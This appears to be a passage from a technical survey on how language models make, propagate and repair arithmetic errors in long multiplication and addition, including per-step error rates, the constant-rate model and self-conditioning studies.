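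The network clearly uses carry information at that position. But because the column sums were matched, the replaced state might have contained either the carry alone or the column sum with the carry already added. So even with access to the network's internal states, the researchers could not tell which operation caused the off-by-one errors.

### Why these figures are not step error rates

Calculating a per-step error rate requires a count of steps, and a model that gives only the final answer may not carry out the schoolbook steps at all. In long multiplication, the last digit is the easiest because it takes only one digit product, while the first may depend on carries through the whole calculation. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks*, found that older models were better at predicting the first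 digit than the last. On products of two five-digit numbers, Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13.

Gambardella and colleagues think the models round the operands. For 592 × 392, rounding to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the true answer, 232,064. They also found that the probability Llama 2-13B assigned to the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 when they supplied all the digits before it. Long multiplication doesn't use those digits to compute the last one, so the model was evidently using a different method.

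Fine-tuning can make the last digit accurate without making the whole answer reliable. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on products of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits but fell to about 10% in the middle. They conclude that the models learn shortcuts from a few input digits rather than the method of multiplication. The accuracy pattern alone can't support a conclusion this strong, because the middle columns also combine the most digit products in the schoolbook method. The transformer trained with spaces also learned the middle digits last, even though it used carry information.

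Some answer-only models do compute digit products. In the network that Bai and colleagues examined, the first layer combines pairs of digits, and the second retrieves the pairs needed for each column of the answer. But the network doesn't build the rows of a written multiplication, so a "step" would need a separate definition for its internal operations.

Calculating a per-step error rate from Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers assumes that the model performed the schoolbook steps, and there is no evidence that it did. The model got the tens digit wrong in about 21% of all the problems. In a two-digit by two-digit product, that digit depends on three digit products and two additions, so 21% would correspond to an error rate of about 5% for each of the five operations. Earlier wrong digits may also have affected some of the model's tens digits.

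## What happens after a mistake: inheritance, cancellation and repair

A mistake in written working usually makes the later lines wrong too, but sometimes a second mistake cancels the first or the model corrects it.

### The computation graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents a calculation as a computation graph. Each node is one value, such as a digit of the question, a carry or a partial product. Arrows lead to a node from its parents, the values used to compute it. The graph for long multiplication has five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit of a number, carrying, and joining digits into a number.

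A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from the question. If each line of 1234 × 5678 is one node, the four rows are in layer 1, the first two sums are in layers 2 and 3, and the answer is in layer 4. The full graph is deeper because the carries within a row also form a chain.

To classify a node, the checker needs to know whether its value is right and whether that value follows from the parents' values as the model wrote them. Dziri and colleagues distinguish four cases:

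- A node is fully correct if its value and operation are right, and so are those of every node it depends on.
- A local error is a wrong result from right inputs.
- A propagation error is a correct operation on at least one wrong input. This is the same as an inherited error.
- A restoration error is a right value that doesn't follow from the node's inputs.

The carry slip in 1234 × 5678 produces one local error and two propagation errors. The four rows before it are fully correct.

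| Line as the model writes it | Correct result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | 96,252 | Local error |
| 106,252 + 740,400 = 846,652 | 836,652 | Propagation error |
| 846,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,016,652 | 7,006,652 | Propagation error |

If the model had instead written 106,252 + 740,400 = 836,652, that line would be a restoration error. The addition is wrong by 10,000, but 836,652 is the right value, and the final answer is also right. The text doesn't show why. The model may have made a second slip that happened to cancel the first, or it may have worked out the correct sum without writing down the steps.

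Errors can also cancel within a line, even when the model makes no new mistake there. In the correct second sum, the ten-thousands column is 9 + 4 = 13, so the next column is 7 plus a carry of 1, or 8. After the slip, the ten-thousands column is 0 + 4, with no carry, and the next column is 1 + 7, which is also 8. The extra 1 makes up for the missing carry, so the final answer has only one wrong digit. By the definitions above, this 8 is still a propagation error because it comes from a correct operation on wrong inputs.

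A line with both a wrong input and a new mistake has no category. For example, if the model writes 106,252 + 740,400 = 846,752, one input is wrong and the hundreds digit of the sum should be 6, not 7. A checker should record both errors.

### From wrong lines to a step error rate

After the carry slip, three of the seven lines are wrong (43%), although only one operation failed. Five lines (the four rows and the first sum) had correct inputs, and one of those five failed. If each line counts as a step, the observed error rate is 1 in 5.

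The difference is larger in longer calculations. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 20 rows and 19 sums. If the model slips only in the first row, that row and all 19 sums will normally be wrong, which is 20 of 39 lines (51%). Only the 20 rows had the right inputs, so the observed slip rate is 1 in 20. If the only slip is in the last sum instead, one line is wrong. The share of wrong lines therefore depends on where the model slips as well as how often.

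Another option is to count failed operations among all the lines, whatever their inputs, which gives 1 in 7 for the carry slip. But this combines lines that have correct inputs with lines that don't, and a model may be less reliable once its working contains a mistake. The task also changes slightly, since 106,252 has one more digit than the number it replaced. This count would also treat a silent repair as a failure, because the repaired line doesn't follow from its inputs. Calculating the step error rate only from lines with correct inputs, and reporting repairs separately, avoids these problems and is the better method.

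### Error types by depth in GPT-3 and GPT-4

Dziri and colleagues applied these categories to two OpenAI models in the first half of 2023. They gave GPT-4 a few worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuned GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on products with full working. The working spelled out each digit product and carry in words, then added all the shifted rows in one expression. Models were much worse at multiplication then, and GPT-4 without examples got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right.

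For both models, almost all nodes in the first layers were fully correct, but the share fell steeply toward zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized single steps but couldn't combine them.

The same pattern would appear in a model that could combine steps correctly but had a small, constant error rate per step. A deep node is fully correct only if everything before it is, so the share of fully correct nodes has to fall with depth. Propagation errors will also tend to outnumber local errors, because one local error can spoil many later lines. The local error rate among nodes with correct inputs would be more informative, since it shows whether the steps become less reliable with depth.

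### Right answers from wrong working

Dziri and colleagues also looked at products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, and found that 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. They don't name the model for this figure, but they describe the problem size as unseen in training. That fits the fine-tuned GPT-3, whose worked examples went up to three digits by two.

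Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized answers from its original training text, where a product is more likely to appear than the steps leading to it. Memorization alone seems unlikely to explain most of the cases, because there are 810,000 products of this size. The model could also have worked out parts of the answer directly from the question, since they found that models learn shortcuts for the first and last digits.

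Some of the errors may not have affected the answer, because two errors can cancel each other or a wrong value may not be used in later steps. The scoring also counted any node that was not in the correct graph as wrong, so an unnecessary extra step would count as an error.

The 82.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with the near-zero rate of restoration errors in multiplication, because a correct answer that doesn't follow from the lines above it is a restoration error. Correct answers may have been so rare at this problem size that they hardly affected the overall share of restoration errors. In that case, the 82.3% would describe a small and unusual group of problems.

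Still, it shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of correct working. If the figure held for a model that got 50 of 100 products right, only about 9 of the 100 calculations would be free of errors, so an estimate of step accuracy based on the 50 correct answers would be too high.

Finding out whether the written steps produce the answer requires an experiment, such as changing a step and checking whether the answer changes. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors into the working for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Models from DeepSeek's R1 family left the error uncorrected in the text but still gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The paper's explanation is that the models correct the error internally without writing the correction down. Another possibility it gives is that they ignore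 the working and solve the problem again when they write the answer.

Either route works only if the model can solve the problem without the working, as it can with many school word problems. Long products are harder, and GPT-5's accuracy on them was low with minimal working in tests by Kreitner and colleagues. The answer to a long multiplication probably depends much more on the written lines, so a slip that the model doesn't openly correct is more likely to make the answer wrong.

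### Training models to correct their slips

Wu and colleagues built their error-generating program to test whether models can learn to make such corrections from examples. They fine-tuned two versions of each of their small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, one of them only on correct working. For the other, 20% of the examples contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct line. The training rewarded the model only for what came after a wrong line, not for producing the wrong line.

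Wu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 products. Training with inserted errors raised accuracy by less than five percentage points for every model. To see why, they cut the working off right after the first error and had the error-trained model continue. Some of these errors came from the program, and others were mistakes made by the version trained on clean working. They counted an error as recognized if the model announced a mistake on the next line, and as corrected if it also got the line after that right.

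Qwen recognized 100% of the program's errors and corrected 99%, but it recognized 78% of the real slips and corrected only 40%. Gemma's recognition rate fell from 83% on the program's errors to 20% on real slips. Llama could not correct real slips, but it was also very weak at the task, getting only 2% of products right after training on clean working.

A 40% correction rate is consistent with Qwen's small gain in accuracy. The clean version already got 92% of products right. If a single slip caused each failure in the other 8%, correcting 40% of those slips would add about three percentage points.

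Wu and colleagues attribute the drop from 99% to 40% to a mismatch between the program's errors and the ones models make by themselves. They argue that a model has to practice on its own mistakes, as it does in reinforcement learning. The mismatch is more likely to be in where the errors occur. The program put errors on randomly chosen lines, most of which Qwen would normally get right. Real errors happen on the lines that are hardest for the model, and those lines are probably still hard when it tries again. The mismatch can't be mainly in the wrong numbers, because the program could reproduce nearly all of the models' real errors.

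Consistent with this, the models often wrote the same wrong line again after recognizing an error, and making their output more random did not help much. How often this happened is unclear. Wu and colleagues say that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of its failed corrections, but also that models that recognize an error without correcting it "almost always" repeat it. Out of 100 real slips, Qwen left 60 uncorrected, including 38 that it had recognized. A quarter of 60 is 15, so it repeated the error in at most 15 of those 38 cases.

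Wu and colleagues also considered whether multiplication is a bad test because checking a line is about as hard as computing it. They repeated the experiment with small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for Qwen and Llama, but not for Gemma. Recognition still fell sharply, in Qwen's case from 94% on the program's errors to 8% on real ones, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

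The experiment has several limits. The real slips came from a matching model trained on clean data, so the model trained on errors was not strictly correcting its own work. Corrections made several lines later did not count. Wu and colleagues trained no models with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that it would have worked better. All three models are tiny by current standards.

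### Why a model can add but fail to check

A model may overlook a wrong sum even when it can do the addition perfectly. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Validation Gap* with four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They gave the models short word problems that involve adding two single-digit numbers, each with a solution to judge. In one version, the equation and the conclusion disagree (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples). In another, the equation and the conclusion contain the same mistake (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples).

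A model got credit only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one. Average accuracy ranged from 61% to 99% when the mistake was only in the equation, but from 3% to 41% when the conclusion had the same wrong number. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had the highest accuracy in the first case and the lowest in the second. Yet all four models completed the equations correctly every time when asked for the sum.

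Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. Certain heads in the lower and middle layers compare the digits of the equation's result with those of the conclusion. The correct sum appears only in higher layers, after this comparison. When the researchers fed the activity of a high layer back into a low one, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on matching mistakes rose from 12% to roughly 93%, if their reported gain of 81% means percentage points.

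This matters for long multiplication because most slips leave the working consistent. After the carry slip, the first sum is 106,252 and the next line starts with the same number, so a check that only compares numbers would find nothing wrong. It could catch a copying mistake, such as a row written as 7404 in one place and 7440 in another. Models of this kind should therefore catch more copying mistakes than carry or partial-product mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, and Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only single-digit addition.

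Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B just before it wrote the sum of two three-digit numbers. The probes read the correct hundreds digit with more than 90% accuracy on a set of sums of which the model got about half wrong. Other probes predicted whether the model was about to make a mistake, also with more than 90% accuracy. Sun and colleagues caution that the network may contain only partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probe cleans up.

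They then used a probe to flag suspicious additions in the written working for word problems. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and the researchers had the model redo each of them after a short message saying that the step looked suspicious. The model corrected only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. Like the real slips in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the wrong steps were all ones that the model had already found hard.

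### Repair in reasoning models

Larger models also miss their own mistakes more often than other people's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures this difference, which it calls a blind spot, by presenting the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own output. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models in its main comparison and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of this difference comes from the test's design. When the test uses real errors that a model had left uncorrected, that model's score on its own errors is necessarily zero.

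*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites the finding that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Many of these models could evidently correct the error but didn't do so unprompted. A prompt to look again isn't always enough, however, since Gemma 2 2B failed to fix most flagged additions.

Reasoning models, which train on long written solutions and often recheck their work, may not need the prompt. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-4B openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors inserted into GSM8K solutions and 81.9% of those inserted into solutions to the harder MATH500 problems. The rate varies widely between model families, and the R1 models recovered from less than 6% on GSM8K. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) also found large differences between models when it inserted arithmetic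 errors. Some models identified and corrected the errors, others carried on regardless, and one changed its approach without mentioning the error.

Repair also varies with the task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on problems where their working contained at least one detected failure. The reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) changed models' reasoning partway through and describes a trade-off between robustness and the amount of computation. It found that even a change of writing style could make recovery harder.

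None of these studies measures repair in long multiplication, but its effect on accuracy is simple to estimate. If a model's step error rate is ε and it repairs a fraction r of its slips before they affect the answer, the rate of lasting errors is

ε × (1 − r)

If a model makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 steps, correcting 40% of them, as Qwen2.5-Math does, would leave about 1 lasting error per 1,667 steps. Qwen3-4B's correction rate of 81.9% would leave about 1 per 5,500. The second figure is probably too optimistic for multiplication, because the 81.9% rate was measured on inserted errors, and Wu and colleagues found that real errors are much harder to correct.

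## How a constant error rate per step limits the length of a calculation

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 800 steps. Even a language model that averages only one lasting error per 1,667 steps would get about 38% of such products wrong. This estimate uses the constant-rate model, the simplest account of how small errors add up over a long calculation.

### The formula and its assumptions

If p is the step accuracy, a model gets one step right with probability p, two steps with probability p × p, and all N steps with probability

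success = p^N

At p = 0.99, the chance of getting 100 steps right is only 37%. The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Constant rate: every step is equally likely to go wrong, whether it is a digit product or a carry, and whether it comes early or late.
- Independence: an error on one step doesn't make errors on other steps more or less likely.
- No repair: any error makes the final answer wrong, so the model never corrects itself and errors never cancel.

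Repair is the easiest to account for. If a fraction r of errors is later corrected, the step error rate ε can be replaced with the rate of lasting errors, ε × (1 − r). Assuming a constant rate is a bigger problem, because the error rate can rise as a task goes on.

Accuracy also depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps overall. If these errors are independent, it gets 13% of ten-digit products right. If it instead makes no errors on half the problems and makes errors on 2% of steps in the other half, the average is still 1%, but it gets 51% of the products right because its errors are concentrated in fewer answers.

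Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The horizon length H is the number of steps a model can complete with probability s of making no errors, if it gets each step right with probability p. Usually s is set to 50%, which gives a horizon of 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. When the error rate ε = 1 − p is small, the horizon is about 0.69/ε, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long.

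The same small gain in step accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon much more when a model is already accurate. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% raises it from 69 steps to 77, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% doubles it from 346 to 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

But a 50% horizon is a lenient standard for arithmetic. At p = 0.999, a model's success rate stays at or above 99% for only 10 steps, barely more than the 8 steps in a two-digit by two-digit product.

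### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known version of this argument comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who argued in 2023 that language models will always be unreliable over long answers because they write one token at a time. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), reproduces his post sharing the slides from his opening statement at a New York University debate. In his argument, each token has probability e of leaving the tree of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He argued that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

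On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun acknowledged that the argument treats errors as independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check their output. A reply to *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* similarly objects that a model can revise a wrong answer while writing out its reasoning.

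Tokens are also the wrong unit for multiplication. In the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 was far more accurate with long written working than with almost none. If every token had the same chance of causing a fatal error, GPT-5's scores would imply about one fatal error per 390,000 tokens with long working and one per 11 with almost none. Written working adds tokens but makes each operation easier, and some of the extra tokens may go to checking. N should therefore count the operations the calculation needs, however many tokens the model uses to write them.

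### From steps to digits

With N = 2n² for two n-digit numbers, the constant-rate model gives these success rates:

| Digits in each operand | Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 72% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 72 | 48% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 20 | 800 | 0.03% | 45% | 92% |

A model with 99% per-step accuracy gets most four-digit products right and almost no 20-digit ones. Its per-step accuracy is the same in both cases, so a steep fall in correct answers doesn't by itself show that the model stops using the right method at some length.

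To convert the horizon from steps to digits, set 2n² equal to H:

n = √(H/2) ≈ 0.59/√ε for a 50% success rate

At a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, a model has a 50% chance of correctly multiplying two numbers of about 6 digits each. At p = 0.999, the length rises to about 19 digits. The number of steps the model can complete with a 50% chance of no error rises tenfold, from 69 to 693, but the operands get only about three times as long (√10 ≈ 3.2) because the number of steps grows with the square of their length. For addition, which takes one step per column, the same improvement would increase the length from 69 digits to 693.

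When a task grows by one step at a time, halving the error rate per step doubles the length a model can handle with the same overall accuracy. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a summary that describes text generation in this way. In long multiplication, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of digits, so halving the error rate allows only 41% more digits, and doubling the digits requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. A modest gain in operand length between two generations of models can therefore reflect a large drop in the error rate per step.

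### Estimating the step error rate from whole answers

The formula also works backwards. If a model gets a share A of its products right, then

p = A^(1/N)

The Qwen2.5-Math model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on correct working got 92% of four-digit products right. With N = 32 steps, the per-step accuracy p is 0.92^(1/32), or 99.74%, which is about one error in 380 steps. When failures are rare, dividing the failure rate by N gives nearly the same error rate, in this case 8% / 32 = 0.25%. Both calculations estimate the rate of uncorrected errors, because an error that the model corrects doesn't affect its score.

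A per-step error rate depends on what counts as a step. If each of the seven main lines of the working is one step, the same 92% accuracy on the whole calculation means about one error in 84 steps.

The choice of step also affects predictions for longer numbers. If every elementary operation has the same error rate, doubling the length of the operands quadruples N, so the new success rate is the old one to the fourth power. If every line has the same error rate instead, N only roughly doubles, because there are 2n − 1 lines. Starting from 92% on four-digit products, the two assumptions give very different results:

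| Digits in each operand | Same error rate per operation | Same error rate per line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 92% |
| 8 | 72% | 84% |
| 20 | 12% | 63% |

These are not forecasts for the Qwen model, which trained only on four-digit products and might fail on longer ones for other reasons. Splitting every operation into the same number of smaller steps would leave the predictions unchanged, because N would still grow with the square of the length. The difference comes from lines getting longer as the operands do. A 20-digit row contains 20 digit products, so a model would probably be less reliable on it than on a four-digit row.

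In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested longer products by having three models multiply 7869 by numbers of various lengths, usually with 200 attempts per length. They prompted the models to list the partial products and then add them. Because one operand always has four digits, the calculation takes roughly 8 steps per digit of the other operand, so the step count grows in proportion to that operand's length instead of its square.

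Raju and Netrapalli's fitted curves cross 50% accuracy at about 8 digits for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and at about 12 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These lengths correspond to 64 and 96 steps, which gives error rates of about 1 in 93 and 1 in 139 per step. If the constant-rate model were right, any other length would give the same estimates, but they report that a formula of this form fits their data poorly. An estimate from one length is therefore only a rough average for calculations of that size.

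A perfect score sets only an upper limit on the error rate, and the true rate could be far lower. In Mohsenvand's comparison, the three strongest models each got all 20 of their 20-digit products right. At 95% confidence, this rules out a success rate below about 86% for each model, and therefore more than about one lasting error per 5,300 steps.

### A direct test on long addition

*AI-rithmetic*, the February 2026 study of addition by Bie and colleagues, is the closest direct test of the constant-rate model. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they gave each model 100 pairs of random numbers to add without written working. They ignored commas and graded the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so a response with two numbers counted as right if either was correct.

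All the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually computed the sum with a short Python script, but it still failed when it didn't use the tool or when it miscopied the result. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers with simple rules. A runaway answer is at least 50% longer than the true sum, and a few ran to thousands of digits. An answer is misaligned if at least its first six digits match the sum of the same two numbers with one of them shifted by up to ten places. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. A random answer would pass the misalignment test about 0.002% of the time.

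An answer counts as a close-carry mistake only if its first wrong digit from the left is off by 1 in the direction that a wrong close carry would produce. A random wrong digit would fit this rule about 2% of the time, so few of the matches can be due to chance. Only 543 answers across all the models fit both the misalignment and close-carry rules.

Together, misalignment and close carries account for more than half of every model's mistakes:

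| Model | Mistakes that fit either rule | Most common shift in misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place |

Unlike Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment mistakes.

### The coin-flip model of close carries

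To test whether close-carry mistakes are independent, Bie and colleagues use a model with a single parameter. It assumes that the language model writes the answer from left to right and gets every digit right until it reaches a close carry. There it makes a mistake with probability q, as if it had flipped a biased coin. If it gets the digit right, it continues to the next close carry and flips the same coin again. A sum with k close carries comes out right with probability

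(1 − q)^k

This is the constant-rate model with close carries as the only steps that can fail. If each close carry fails with probability q, the chance of getting exactly i of them right before the first failure is q(1 − q)^i. First mistakes should therefore become steadily rarer from left to right, because fewer answers are still correct at each later close carry.

The test used sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and included only answers that were right or had a close-carry mistake. For each model, q was set to match the model's overall error rate on those answers. The test then compared the number of close carries the model got right before its first mistake with the coin-flip prediction.

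If a model got half of these sums right, its error rate per close carry, q, would be about 4.5%, and its first mistake should fall on the first close carry about twice as often as on the last. If every column counted as a step, the same results would give an error rate of 0.9% per step, because there are five times as many columns as close carries.

The observed positions often matched the prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, the one nearest the units. Bie and colleagues connect this to the models' generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits.

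This is fairly good evidence that close-carry mistakes are independent in some models, but it supports only part of the constant-rate model. The total number of mistakes had to match because q was fitted to it, so the comparison tested only their positions. Every sum also had 15 close carries, so the comparison doesn't show whether q stays the same as sums get longer, which a prediction for longer calculations would need. It also doesn't show what q would be with written working.

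### Misalignment

Misalignment doesn't fit the coin-flip model, because one misalignment ruins the whole answer. If a model lines up two 75-digit numbers wrongly, it can add every column correctly and still get nearly every digit of the sum wrong. Bie and colleagues saw this in the number of single-digit edits needed to correct each answer. Close-carry mistakes usually needed only a few edits, but misaligned answers often needed a great many.

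The chance of misalignment doesn't rise smoothly with length. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 99-digit number divides evenly, while a 98-digit number ends with a two-digit token. GPT-5 may therefore be more accurate on the longer sum, which would be impossible if accuracy were p^N.

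The most common shifts also suggest that tokens play a part in misalignment. Models most often shifted a number by what appears to be one token: three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to use three-digit tokens, and one place for the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit per token. But the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment mistakes, so longer tokens may help with alignment except when a number doesn't divide evenly into them.

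A simple way to include misalignment is to give it a separate probability m for the whole problem:

success = (1 − m) × p^N

Leaving out m can badly distort an estimate of the step error rate. Suppose a model misaligns 10% of sums and makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 column additions. It will get about 81% of 100-digit sums right. Calculating p from that score alone gives an error rate of about 1 in 490, twice the true rate. For ten-digit sums, the estimate is about 1 in 87, more than 11 times the true rate. The model would appear to make fewer errors per step on longer sums, although its step error rate is the same for both lengths.

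The counterpart in written multiplication is a row shifted by the wrong number of places. A product of two 20-digit numbers has 19 rows that need shifting, so a model that misplaced 1 row in 100 would get about 17% of its products wrong for this reason alone. Spreading these failures over the 800 steps in N, which leaves out copying, would give an apparent rate of one arithmetic error in about 4,200 steps, even if the model got every digit product and column addition right.

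## Why the error rate changes during a calculation

The constant-rate model treats every step as equally likely to fail. In a more general version, each step has its own hazard: hᵢ is the chance that step i goes wrong when all the steps before it were right. The chance of a correct calculation is then

success = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N)

If every hazard equals ε, the product is p^N again. When the hazards are small, the product is close to e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazards, so the chance of success depends mainly on how fast S grows as the calculation gets longer.

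Error rates can differ a lot between steps without changing the result. For example, if only close carries can fail, the constant-rate model still works with an average rate for all columns, provided close carries are as common in longer sums as in shorter ones.

An error rate that rises during the calculation is a bigger problem. Suppose it is 0.002% at the first step and rises by 0.002 percentage points at each later step. Over 100 steps it averages about 0.1%, and the success rate is 90%, the same as with a constant error rate of 0.1%. Over the 800 steps of a 20-digit product, the success rate is 45% with the constant error rate and 0.2% with the rising one.

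Accuracy falls as calculations get longer even if the per-step error rate is constant, so a fall alone doesn't show that the rate is rising. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones, and the models rarely recovered from a wrong first answer. Detecting a change in the per-step error rate requires checking the individual steps.

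### Harder steps and later steps

Some steps are harder than others. When a model writes only the answer to a sum, it has to anticipate each carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that two small models, a Mistral and a Gemma, tended to get the carry right only if the next column was enough to determine it. In 252 + 163, the tens add up to 11, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are, but in 256 + 142 they add up to 9, so the model also has to check the units.

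*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues more broadly that errors depend on a few key tokens, and cites an estimate that 9% of tokens in natural text are key tokens. That figure may not apply to arithmetic. Even if errors are concentrated in key tokens, the chance of an error-free text could still fall exponentially with length. If the share of key tokens stays the same, as the paper proposes, a text twice as long has twice as many places where an error is likely.

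Serval (2026) measured the hazards of different operations separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. In a 400-step bookkeeping task, each message gave Qwen3-8B a record with a short code and two integers. The model had to write a running count of the records, copy the code and add the integers, or report a duplicate if it had seen the code before. Its earlier replies stayed in the context, and it ran without thinking.

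Over 20 runs, the model made no mistakes in 8,000 updates of the count. Its error rate for copying codes and adding integers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. For recognizing duplicates, its chance of an error per step rose from 0.19% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the rest.

Part of this rise came from the task, because some duplicates repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can only happen late in a run. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it wrongly reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second, possibly because there were more old codes to confuse them with.

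Steps in a long multiplication also differ in how far back the model must look for their inputs. A digit product needs two digits of the question and the latest carry, while a later addition may need a row from many lines earlier. The per-step error rate could therefore rise toward the end because the later steps are harder, even if the model's reliability on each kind of step stays the same throughout. No study seems to have measured this in multiplication.

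### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues, whose horizon formula assumes a constant error rate, also tested that assumption. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its value, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The task required no planning, and the model had all the data it needed.

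All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, reaching that point would have taken about 69 turns.

The first turn, however, is easier than the others because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number and repeat it. From the second turn on, it also has to add, and the totals tend to get larger. Models were nearly perfect on lookups alone and on additions alone. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running sum of numbers given to them directly, and faster on the full task. The error rate is therefore probably higher after the first turn partly because the later steps are harder.

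To follow the error rate over time, Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. This measure doesn't count inherited errors as new mistakes, but unlike the step error rate, it includes turns that start from a wrong total. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the runs went on.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

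Accuracy might have declined because the context got longer or because the model was affected by the mistakes already in that context, an effect called self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, which shows an effect of context length. With the number of turns held constant, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, so the errors caused the extra decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learned to predict likely text, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

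Other work supports both effects. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) separately varied the length and correctness of a model's earlier output and found that each affected later accuracy. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models that were confident at first still made mistakes after seeing errors. Their accuracy when the context had no errors was a poor predictor of their accuracy when it did.

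Self-conditioning means that a wrong value makes the model more likely to get the next step wrong. This is different from inheriting a wrong value. Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. It still added 1 correctly at each step, so these errors were inherited.

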